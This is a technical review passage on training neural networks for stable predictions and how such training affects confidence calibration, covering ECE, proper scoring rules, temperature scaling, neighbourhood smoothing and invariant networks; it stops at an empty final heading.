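# Training for stable predictions and its effect on confidence estimates

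## Prediction stability, confidence and how each is measured

Many machine learning methods train a model to give the same output when its input changes in a way that should not matter, such as adding a little noise to a photograph, cropping its edge, or rewording a question. Engineers use this training to make models robust. It also changes the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, and some methods make these probabilities better while others make them worse.

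Stability measures how much a model's outputs change when its input changes slightly, while calibration measures how well its probabilities match how often it is right. A model can have either without the other. For example, an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, might label a photograph of a fox "dog" with a probability of 99%, and give the same label and probability after the file is compressed, slightly cropped or altered with noise. The classifier is stable under these changes, but if it treats every fox this way, it is wrong about every fox while reporting a 99% probability of being right.

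A claim that a prediction is stable must also specify what kind of change it is stable under. One kind is a small perturbation of the input. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, show two neighbouring video frames of a fox that a person cannot tell apart. A leading classifier of the time gave "fox" 27% on one frame and 63% on the other, so a 50% threshold detects the fox in only one of them. For language models, the relevant change is often rewording a question without changing its meaning. A third kind of change is retraining the model while keeping the input the same. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, list the initial weights, the order of the data and the stochastic optimisation itself as sources of randomness in a training run. Two trained copies of a network can each be robust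 to input noise and still disagree about the same photograph, so evidence about stability under one kind of change doesn't carry over to the others.

### The training objective

Most of these methods add a penalty to ordinary training. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$, and $x'$ for an altered version of $x$. The general objective is

$$L(x, x') = L_{\text{task}}(x) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

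The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ is lower when answers are correct. The second term is a consistency loss, in which the divergence $D$ is small when two outputs are alike and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much that likeness counts. This term contains no label, so two matching wrong answers lower it as much as two matching right ones.

Zheng and colleagues gave this objective an early and very general form, which they called stability training. (They cite an earlier related method, virtual adversarial training, published by Miyato and colleagues in 2015.) At each training step they made $x'$ by adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of $x$. They computed the task loss only on the clean image, whereas data augmentation would also train the network to classify the noisy copy. They did this because an image-ranking network trained on the noisy copies as ordinary examples scored much lower,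 falling from 7,312 without noise to 5,065 at the strongest noise setting. With the consistency loss instead, a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, kept its accuracy on clean images (77.9% against 77.8%) and gained on heavily compressed ones (67.9% against 61.1%). *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) later compared the method with data augmentation and found it about as good or better on specific distortions, and more robust to distortions absent from training.

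The divergence can also measure stability when it is applied to test inputs and their altered copies. Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between their image-ranking network's features for an image and for its compressed copy. The distance was below 0.1 for 76% of pairs before stability training and for 86% after. They did not measure calibration.

The choice of $D$ matters for confidence, and the 2016 paper contains an instructive slip. Zheng and colleagues name the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as their $D$ for classification, but the formula they print is the cross-entropy. For two probability vectors $p = f(x)$ and $q = f(x')$ the two quantities differ by the entropy of $p$:

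$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k \;=\; H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

The KL divergence between two identical outputs is always zero, but their cross-entropy depends on how confident they are. It is 0.69 when both outputs are 50/50 and 0.06 when both are 99/1. If a network minimises the printed formula with gradients flowing through both outputs, it can therefore keep lowering its loss after its predictions have become stable. It does this by growing more confident, whether or not the predictions are right.

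The main families of methods differ in what they compare and how they enforce the likeness:

- Noise and adversarial training compare an input with a disturbed copy, where the disturbance is either random or the most damaging one that a search can find.
- Neighbourhood smoothing compares two different training examples that lie close together in the network's internal representation.
- Hard-target methods take the class that the model ranks first on one version of an input and train the model to give that class full probability on another version.
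- Lipschitz-constrained networks need no penalty, because their layers limit how far the output can move for a given movement of the input.
- Mixing methods blend two inputs and train the network to output the same blend of their labels.
- Some training schemes for language models reward an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same question.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

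A classifier first computes a raw score for every class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, $c(x) = \max_k p_k$. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. Doubling all the logits raises the confidence to 0.87 without changing the order of the classes. Because confidence depends on the spread of the logits, training can change it without improving accuracy.

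Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to words, prompting it to write down a percentage, or counting how often its sampled answers agree. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the written percentage, which works even for commercial models whose internal probabilities researchers can't access. They caution that the percentage may partly reflect how the model follows instructions or how they framed the prompt.

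### What calibration means

Against the confidence $c(x)$ stands the correctness probability $a(x)$, the true chance that the model's answer to $x$ is right. Confidence above the frequency of being right is overconfidence, and confidence below it is underconfidence. Nobody can read $a(x)$ off a single labelled example, which shows only a right answer or a wrong one. The usual definition of calibration therefore works with groups. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

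$$\Pr\big(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration requires 80% of the answers given at confidence 0.8 to be right. This is a weaker condition than $c(x) = a(x)$ at every input. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that one calibrated forecaster can put the chance of rain on some day at 60% while another, also calibrated, puts it at 30%, because the two average over different sets of days.

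Even this weaker property is useful in practice. In one of their examples, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever it is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule, and their average loss will be exactly what the forecast leads them to expect. The rule is no longer justified if the forecast is uncalibrated.

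### Measuring calibration

The commonest measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

If a model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9 and gets 75 right, then makes another 100 at 0.6 and gets 60 right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the 0.9 bin and zero in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is $\tfrac12 \times 0.15 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 0.075$.

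ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. For that, drop the absolute value. With $r_i = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the signed calibration error is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - r_i),$$

or average confidence minus accuracy. It is positive for overconfidence; in the example it is $+0.075$. Had the model got 75 right in the lower group as well, a surplus of 0.15 and a shortfall of 0.15 would have cancelled to a signed error of zero, with an ECE of 0.15. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, a study of Lipschitz-constrained image classifiers, consider such cancellation between bins rare, since miscalibration tends to run one way. That may hold for one image classifier on one dataset. It is a poor assumption for language models, whose errors change sign between hard and easy questions.

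ECE also has defects. Its value depends on the bins, which researchers choose differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten. Errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel, as Horowitz and Gal note, so ECE can be low even when confidence is bad on particular inputs. Gopalan and Hu think a calibration measure should barely change when a forecast moves from 60% to 59.999%, but the exact form of ECE, which uses no bins, can change a lot.

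The worst defect of ECE is that it can be zero even when confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to trust. This would happen if the model in the example reported its overall accuracy, 0.675, as its confidence for all 200 predictions. ECE does not measure ranking quality, which is how well confidence puts right answers above wrong ones. A common measure of ranking quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a random success has a higher score than a random failure, with ties counting one half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

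Two further measures respond to level and ranking together. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, looks at the probability that the model gave to the true class $y_i$. The Brier score, in the form used here, is the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,\,y_i}, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - r_i)^2 .$$

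Both are proper scoring rules, so their expected value is lowest when the reported probabilities match the true ones. For an answer that is right three times in four, a reported confidence of $q$ has an expected Brier score of $0.75(1-q)^2 + 0.25q^2$, which is lowest at $q = 0.75$. The table shows the measures for three ways of reporting confidence on the same 200 answers, with log loss computed on the two outcomes "right" and "wrong".

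| Confidence reported for the two groups | ECE | Signed error | Brier | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.075 | +0.075 | 0.225 | 0.664 | 0.585 |
| 0.675 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.219 | 0.631 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.618 | 0.585 |

The original reports do worse than the uninformative constant on both proper scores because their overconfidence hurts the scores more than their modest ranking ability helps. Correcting 0.9 to 0.75 keeps the ranking and gives the best scores. ECE does not distinguish between the bottom two rows.

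A network that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies is perfectly stable under noise and rewording. Its ECE is also zero, because it always picks the most common class with confidence equal to that class's share. In stability training, only the task loss penalizes this solution. Horowitz and Gal report a milder version of the problem, in which strong smoothing between neighbours can lower ECE while accuracy and log loss get worse, so they choose their settings by log loss. A drop in ECE alone after stability training is therefore weak evidence that the confidence has become more useful.

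### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts a finished network's confidence with a single number. Guo and colleagues introduced the procedure for calibration:

1. Set aside labelled data that played no part in training the network.
2. Freeze the network and compute its logits on those data.
3. Find the temperature $T > 0$ for which $\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$ has the lowest log loss on them.
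4. Divide the logits of every later input by that $T$.

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from earlier, $T = 2$ lowers confidence from 0.67 to 0.51. The largest logit stays the largest, so the answers and accuracy don't change. The search is over one number and takes a fraction of a second. The method assumes that the held-out data resemble later inputs, and a single temperature cannot correct confidence errors that vary from input to input.

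### Uncertainty in the data and uncertainty from limited knowledge

A correct probability of 0.6 can reflect either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty is aleatoric when the outcome is random given everything in the input, as with a fair die. It is epistemic when the input determines the outcome but the model lacks the data or capacity to work it out. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but reducing aleatoric uncertainty requires adding new information to the input.

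Gopalan and Hu locate both in the squared loss. For a yes-or-no outcome $y$, a predicted probability $p(x)$ and the true probability $p^*(x)$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - p(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(x) - p^*(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(y - p^*(x))^2\big].$$

The last term is the randomness of the world, which no predictor can remove, and the term before it is the predictor's error. Only their sum is observable, so a large loss may mean that the outcome is nearly random, or that it is fully determined but too complex for the model to predict.

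Researchers rarely know $p^*$, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) builds a test in which American life tables supply it. A language model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess falls within a given number of years. The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average. Six chat models were right 52.8% of the time and five reasoning models 54.2%, so both groups guessed nearly as well as possible. But the chat models stated an average confidence of 66.5%, against 53.5% for the reasoning models. The chat models' average confidence would have been too high even for the best possible guesses, so bad guessing explains little of their overconfidence.

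Disagreement between retrained copies of a model is one sign of uncertainty due to limited data, since the copies may make different predictions where the data don't determine the answer. Training that removes the disagreement can hide this uncertainty without reducing it.

### Are current models overconfident?

Whether a change in confidence helps depends on how well calibrated the model was to begin with. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer, deeper networks were not well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.26%. Most of their other models and datasets had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and the typical error was overconfidence. They suggested, without claiming to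 have shown cause, that a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence in them. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% during a part of training when the log loss on those images got worse.

The claim that modern networks are overconfident, a stock opening for calibration papers ever since, is out of date for image models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that newer designs were both more accurate and better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested a later generation and found consistent underconfidence on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, one of these models, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). On a newly collected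 version of the test set, ECE fell for the newer models and rose for the older ones. Unfamiliar images tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offsets a model's underconfidence or adds to its overconfidence. The pattern may not extend far beyond such benchmarks, since on four sets of medical images calibration depended on the type of architecture and hardly on its generation.

A base language model has learned only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly through instruction tuning on example answers and partly through rewards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) covers models from half a billion to 72 billion parameters and reports that nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered questions directly. Many post-trained versions were not, and they were usually overconfident. When base models reasoned step by step on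 mathematics, however, they became underconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds more overconfidence after instruction tuning in every language tested, including languages unlikely to occur in the tuning data. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests that this may be because developers optimise what they measure. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a confident guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not isolate the effect of these incentives in an experiment.

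Recent tests of finished assistants have also found both overconfidence and underconfidence. Across 11 models and six question sets, Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well. In the 200-question test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 a guesser would get by always stating 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and was underconfident on all four types of question.

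Errors are much larger on much harder tasks. Khaitan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. An audit reduced the set to 87. The model's average stated probability was 0.617, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 0.5 every time. Its AUROC was 0.714, so its probabilities were still somewhat useful for deciding which problem to attempt first. However, keeping only conjectures the model rated at 50% or higher selects for overestimates, and nine successes give only a rough estimate of ranking quality.

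Because the networks start so far apart, the same effect of training can reduce calibration error in one and increase it in another. A method that lowers every confidence by five points would cut the error of the 110-layer network of 2017 from about 16 points to about 11, but raise ConvNeXt's from about 9 to about 14.

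## When similar inputs should receive similar confidence

Neighbourhood smoothing makes a network treat similar training examples alike. The argument for it starts from the noise in the network's confidence. Suppose a classifier labels two photographs of sled dogs "husky", one with confidence 0.99 and the other with 0.70. If both photographs are about equally easy to classify, the difference is noise from training, and at least one of the numbers is wrong. Moving the two values closer together cancels some of that noise, much as averaging the readings of two thermometers in the same room does.

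The argument assumes that the two answers are about equally likely to be right. Two photographs can look alike and lie close together in the network's internal representation, even though one shows a husky in full light and the other shows an animal that could well be a wolf. The network's confidence in its two answers should then differ, and training that removes the difference discards information. Horowitz and Gal turned this premise into three inequalities, which require little more than school algebra.

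### How calibration error spreads

Take two neighbouring inputs, $i$ and $j$. Write $a_i$ for the correctness probability of the network's answer on $i$, $c_i$ for its confidence, and $|a_i - c_i|$ for the calibration error at that single input. One way to get from $a_j$ to $c_j$ is to go from $a_j$ to $a_i$, then to $c_i$, and then to $c_j$. The direct distance cannot be longer than this detour, so

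$$|a_j - c_j| \;\le\; |a_i - c_i| + |c_i - c_j| + |a_i - a_j|.$$

If the confidence at $i$ is off by 0.02, the confidences at $i$ and $j$ differ by 0.05, and their correctness probabilities differ by 0.03, then the confidence at $j$ is off by at most the sum, 0.10. An accurate confidence at one input therefore limits the error at neighbouring inputs. Smoothing directly reduces only the gap between confidences. The error at $i$ has to be small for some other reason, and the gap between correctness probabilities depends on the data and on which answers the network gives.

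In practice the penalty compares whole probability vectors, $p_i$ and $p_j$. Horowitz and Gal use the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which measures how far each vector lies from their midpoint $m = \tfrac12(p_i + p_j)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_i\|p_j) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\|m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_j\|m).$$

With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0, for identical vectors, to 1. It limits the confidence gap in two steps. A class can gain probability only if other classes lose the same amount, so the largest change in any one class is at most half of the total change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the total change by the square root of the divergence. Together they give

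$$|c_i - c_j| \le \sqrt{2 \ln 2 \cdot \mathrm{JS}(p_i\|p_j)}.$$

For two-class predictions of 0.9/0.1 and 0.6/0.4, the divergence is 0.091. The formula allows a confidence gap of up to 0.36, and the actual gap is 0.30.

The guarantee weakens quickly with distance. A divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of 0.12, and the allowed gaps add up along a chain of neighbours, so five links of 0.01 each allow a gap of 0.59. The result is informative only close to a well-calibrated prediction. It also concerns training examples and a network with fixed weights, so only experiments can show what happens to calibration on new inputs.

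### When agreement rules out calibration

The same detour argument also works in the other direction. Going from $a_i$ to $a_j$ by way of the two confidences and rearranging gives

$$|a_i - c_i| + |a_j - c_j| \;\ge\; |a_i - a_j| - |c_i - c_j|.$$

If the network gives two photographs the same confidence, its two calibration errors add up to at least the gap between the probabilities that its answers are correct. Suppose its answer is right with probability 0.95 on one photograph and 0.60 on the other. Any shared confidence between those values gives a total error of exactly 0.35, and any outside them gives more. Even if the confidences differ, both can be exactly right only if the JS divergence between the predictions is at least 0.088, so a penalty that pushes the divergence lower makes perfect calibration of the pair impossible.

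ECE can miss this error entirely. If a test set has equal numbers of photographs of these two kinds, a network that assigns 0.775 to all of them has an ECE of zero, because it is right on 77.5% of the set. Yet its confidence is wrong by 0.175 on every photograph. The Brier score worsens from 0.144 with the correct confidences to 0.174, and the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.5 because the network no longer gives its safer answers higher confidence than its riskier ones.

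The inequality sets a minimum for the error, but the error may have been above that minimum before smoothing. If the network had assigned 0.99 to both photographs, its summed error would have been 0.43, and moving both to 0.775 would have reduced it. Whether smoothing reduces the error therefore depends on the network's original confidences.

### When averaging helps

To find out when it helps, Horowitz and Gal study an idealised form of smoothing that replaces both probability vectors with their average. They assume that the network gives the same answer on both inputs in every training run, so that averaging the vectors also averages the confidences. Let $e_i = c_i - a_i$ be the signed error at $i$, positive for overconfidence. The summed squared error before averaging is $e_i^2 + e_j^2$. Afterwards it is

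$$\tfrac12(e_i + e_j)^2 + \tfrac12(a_i - a_j)^2.$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves a change of $\tfrac12(a_i - a_j)^2 - \tfrac12(e_i - e_j)^2$. Averaging over training runs, smoothing reduces the expected squared error exactly when

$$(a_i - a_j)^2 < \mathbb{E}\big[(e_i - e_j)^2\big].$$

The left side is the real difference that averaging destroys, and the right side is the difference in errors that it removes. The table applies the rule to two pairs in a single training run.

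| Correctness probabilities | Confidences | Average confidence | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.75 | 0.99 and 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.092 | 0.119 |

In the upper pair, the signed errors are +0.19 and −0.05. They differ by 0.24, far more than the 0.05 between the correctness probabilities, so averaging the confidences removes most of the error. In the lower pair, the signed errors are +0.04 and +0.30. They differ by 0.26, less than the 0.35 between the correctness probabilities, so averaging barely improves the confidence on the easy photograph and raises it on the hard one, where it was already much too high.

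For a single run, averaging helps when the two confidences are more than twice as far apart as the correctness probabilities, or when the input less likely to be classified correctly has the higher confidence. In the lower pair, the network already understated the difference between an easy photograph and a hard one, so averaging made its confidences less accurate.

Averaging cannot remove shared error, the part of a confidence error that neighbouring inputs have in common. If the network is right 80% of the time on both inputs and assigns 0.90 to both, then $e_i - e_j$ is zero and averaging changes nothing. More generally, averaging preserves the pair's average confidence, so it does not change the pair's signed calibration error. This is a serious limitation because a network that is overconfident everywhere has this kind of error.

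Randomness between training runs adds to the difference in errors only if it affects the two neighbours differently. Suppose both have the same average error, their confidences vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and those variations have correlation $\rho$. Averaging the two confidences then helps if the neighbours' probabilities of being correct differ by less than $0.10\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. This limit is 0.14 when the variations are independent, 0.045 at a correlation of 0.9, and zero at a correlation of 1. Horowitz and Gal expect positive correlation within a single network, so they treat 0.14 as an upper bound.

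### Why the penalty needs a proper scoring rule

Like any consistency loss, the penalty uses no labels, so something else has to make the shared confidence correct. The same requirement appears in the inequality for the spread of calibration error, where the error at $i$ must already be small.

Horowitz and Gal use log loss, a proper scoring rule, for that. Two popular alternatives, label smoothing and focal loss, are not proper scoring rules. Label smoothing trains towards targets slightly below 1, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. With ten classes and a typical amount of label smoothing (0.1), the loss is lowest when the network predicts 73% for a class that is right 80% of the time. A network trained this way would give neighbouring inputs the same 73% confidence, so the penalty would not correct the error.

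Log loss averaged over the whole population is lowest at the true probabilities, but training uses a finite set with one label per example. A large network can lower its loss on that set just by raising its confidence, as Guo and colleagues suggested. A smoothing penalty can make it harder for the network to fit each example separately, but if all the examples in a neighbourhood have the same label, full confidence in that label minimises both the log loss and the penalty.

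### NeSCal

Horowitz and Gal built a training method from this analysis and named it NeSCal, for Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on log loss alone for a warm-up period.
2. Pass every training example through the network and link it to the ten others with the most similar features, comparing features from the layer before the output by cosine distance. Keep these links for the rest of training.
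3. Add a penalty to the log loss, equal to a weight $\lambda$ times the average JS divergence across the links.
4. Lower $\lambda$ gradually to zero by the end of training.

The warm-up gives the representation time to become meaningful, since linking unlike examples would force their predictions to agree even where their probabilities of being correct differ. The weight falls later because neighbouring errors may grow more alike as training converges, so averaging would remove less of the error. During each update, the neighbour's prediction is a fixed target. Once two predictions agree, raising their confidence does not lower the JS divergence, but it does lower the cross-entropy formula that Zheng and colleagues printed.

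Horowitz and Gal tested eleven combinations of dataset and network: five with images, three with tables of numbers and three with text. They compared NeSCal with ordinary training on log loss and with six other methods meant to improve calibration, usually training each method with four random seeds. NeSCal had a lower test log loss than ordinary training in all eleven cases, both before and after temperature scaling of every network. After scaling, it had the lowest log loss of all the methods in seven of the eight image and tabular cases.

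The table gives results for six of the eleven cases. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training first and NeSCal second, and ECE is in percent. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Jannis is a tabular dataset, and 20 Newsgroups is a collection of forum posts.

| Dataset and network | Log loss | Log loss after temperature scaling | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
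|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207, 0.184 | 0.186, 0.170 | 2.46, 2.29 | 0.64, 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.197, 0.175 | 0.158, 0.157 | 2.75, 2.39 | 0.70, 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878, 0.803 | 0.849, 0.794 | 5.90, 3.95 | 1.61, 1.63 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470, 1.413 | 1.442, 1.410 | 5.75, 2.02 | 1.98, 1.74 |
| Jannis | 0.713, 0.707 | 0.712, 0.704 | 1.51, 2.09 | 0.93, 0.74 |
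| 20 Newsgroups | 0.813, 0.802 | 0.731, 0.729 | 5.72, 4.80 | 2.08, 3.05 |

The ECE results are weaker. NeSCal had a higher ECE than ordinary training in four of the eleven cases, and other methods often did much better. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, label smoothing had an ECE of 1.39%, compared with 3.95% for NeSCal. Most of that advantage came from the overall level of confidence, which a single temperature can correct. On the CIFAR datasets, the gap between the methods with the highest and lowest ECE was 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before temperature scaling and 0.5 to 1.1 points after it.

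After temperature scaling, NeSCal and ordinary training have similar ECE, so NeSCal's remaining advantage in log loss must come mostly from something other than lower ECE. Part of it comes from accuracy, which rose in nine of the eleven cases, for example from 75.3% to 77.2% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50. Another part comes from better ranking, since the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones improved in all five image cases. NeSCal seems to improve the predictions themselves more than it improves how well confidence matches accuracy.

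The remaining advantage varies a lot. With WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the gain in log loss shrank from 0.022 to 0.001 after temperature scaling, well within the variation between seeds. Almost all of NeSCal's benefit there was a correction to the overall level of confidence, which pairwise averaging is not supposed to provide. A likely reason is that real neighbours sometimes receive different answers, contrary to what the idealised analysis assumes. Averaging predictions of 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 gives 0.5/0.5, which lowers the confidence of both. When NeSCal's penalty took effect on CIFAR-100, about a third of the links joined examples with different predicted classes. Horowitz and Gal did not test this explanation.

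Other experiments support the premise about similar correctness probabilities. Links to nearest neighbours gave a lower log loss than random links in all three comparisons, so making arbitrary predictions agree does not account for the gains. Closer agreement between neighbours also did not always lower the log loss. A constant $\lambda$ made neighbours agree more closely than a declining $\lambda$ in the two ResNet-50 networks that Horowitz and Gal examined, but the declining $\lambda$ gave a lower log loss in all four CIFAR cases.

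The gains were largest where neighbours disagreed substantially at first but still tended to have the same predicted class. Log loss fell by 9% to 12% on the CIFAR datasets, but by less than 1% on Jannis and three other datasets, where neighbours already agreed closely. Tiny-ImageNet had the most disagreement, but only 54% of its links joined examples with the same predicted class, and the gain was 3.9%. These two measurements don't explain every result, since neighbours on 20 Newsgroups disagreed about as much as on CIFAR-10, yet the gain was only 1.3%. Horowitz and Gal suggest that the text network, which used fixed word representations, had less room to learn better features. Making neighbours agree doesn't correct a mistake they share because of poor features.

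When Horowitz and Gal randomly changed 20% or 40% of the training labels, NeSCal lowered ECE in all four tests but lowered log loss in only one.

### Exact invariance and symmetry mismatch

A smoothing penalty is balanced against fit to the labels, so a network can still give neighbouring inputs different predictions if the labels strongly support the difference. Some networks are instead designed so that they cannot distinguish certain inputs. An invariant network gives exactly the same output when a particular transformation, such as a rotation, changes its input. Equivariant networks are more general, because their output changes in a way that matches the transformation. For example, rotating a molecule also rotates the forces the network predicts. Engineers use these designs when data are scarce, since the network does not have to learn the symmetry from examples.

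Whether this helps depends on whether the data have the same symmetry. Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, use three categories from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. Handwritten digits and a half-turn illustrate all of them:

- Correct symmetry: the turned input occurs in the data and has the same label. A half-turn of a 0 is still a 0.
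- Incorrect symmetry: the turned input occurs in the data but has a different label. A half-turn of a 6 is a 9.
- Extrinsic symmetry: the turned input does not occur in the data. A half-turn of a 4 is not a digit anyone writes.

A network that is invariant under half-turns must give a 6 and its turned copy the same answer with the same confidence. Suppose that 60% of the images in this group are sixes and 40% are nines. The best the network can do is to answer "6" every time and be wrong on 40%. Berman and colleagues call this unavoidable part the total dissent. For each set of inputs that the transformation turns into one another, called an orbit, it is the probability of the inputs whose label differs from the most common one:

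$$k(\text{orbit}) = \min_{y} \Pr\big(x \text{ is in the orbit and its label is not } y\big).$$

The sum of the dissent over all orbits is a lower limit on the error rate of any invariant classifier.

The effect on calibration is less direct. If the network assigns 0.6 to every "6", it is right 60% of the time and its ECE is zero. But given the digit's orientation, the answer is certainly right on the sixes and certainly wrong on the nines, so the network's confidence is 0.4 too low on each six and 0.6 too high on each nine. These errors add up to 1, the full gap between the two correctness probabilities, as the inequality of Horowitz and Gal requires for equal confidences. More data would not help, because the network cannot use the image's orientation to tell a 6 from a 9.

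Berman and colleagues derive upper and lower limits on the ECE of invariant classifiers. For two classes, let $m$ be the smallest error rate that dissent forces at any confidence level the network uses. Then $\mathrm{ECE} \le 1 - m$, which is 0.6 for the sixes and nines. More dissent lowers this limit, but this doesn't indicate better calibration, because the worst case under the limit is a model that is often right at a confidence near zero, and dissent restricts how often it can be right. Dissent has the opposite effect on the ECE of an overconfident network. If the network assigned full confidence to every "6", its ECE would be 0.4, and a larger share of nines would increase it.

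The lower limit comes from underconfidence. If symmetry guarantees an accuracy of at least $q$ at every confidence level, then any confidence below $q$ is too low, and

$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge \int_0^{q} r(c)\,(q - c)\,dc,$$

where $r(c)$ describes how often the network uses confidence $c$. This limit has little force. In one worked example, for a network that ignores the order of four points, it comes to 0.001. For a two-class softmax network it is always zero, because the confidence never falls below 0.5 and the guaranteed accuracy never exceeds it. Berman and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between the symmetry of the model and that of the data makes calibration provably worse. That is too strong for ECE, since the network that assigns 0.6 to every "6" has an ECE of zero. (Their lower limit excludes this network by assuming that a model uses every confidence level between 0 and 1.) What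 an incorrect symmetry does force is a higher error rate and wrong confidence on individual inputs.

Their experiments show that ECE can also worsen. They built a set of three-dimensional spirals with two labels, varied how often a point's vertical position affected its label, and trained a network that ignored vertical position. When vertical position mattered most often, the network's accuracy was below about 70% and its ECE reached 25%. Both measures improved as vertical position mattered less often, while those of an unconstrained network stayed roughly level. The invariance did not make poor calibration unavoidable, because reporting the frequency of the more common label in each orbit would have given an ECE of zero on these data, but training did not produce that solution.

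Photographs of galaxies have no natural up or down, so rotating one should not change a network's prediction. As Berman and colleagues made networks invariant to finer rotations, their accuracy rose, but their expected calibration error (ECE) fluctuated without steadily improving.

Further experiments tested networks that predict a quantity along with separate estimates of its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In one test, a network had to learn a noiseless, swirling pattern of arrows that did not fit its built-in symmetry. It predicted arrows of almost zero length and compensated with a very large estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. A user would have concluded that the process was random and that a better model could not help, but the error came from the network's design.

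Berman and colleagues call this misattribution aleatoric bleed. On a second pattern with the right symmetry, the equivariant network fitted well and showed less of it. For ten chemical properties of real molecules on which an invariant and an ordinary network had similar accuracy, the invariant network had less aleatoric bleed on four and more on six.

### Excessive invariance

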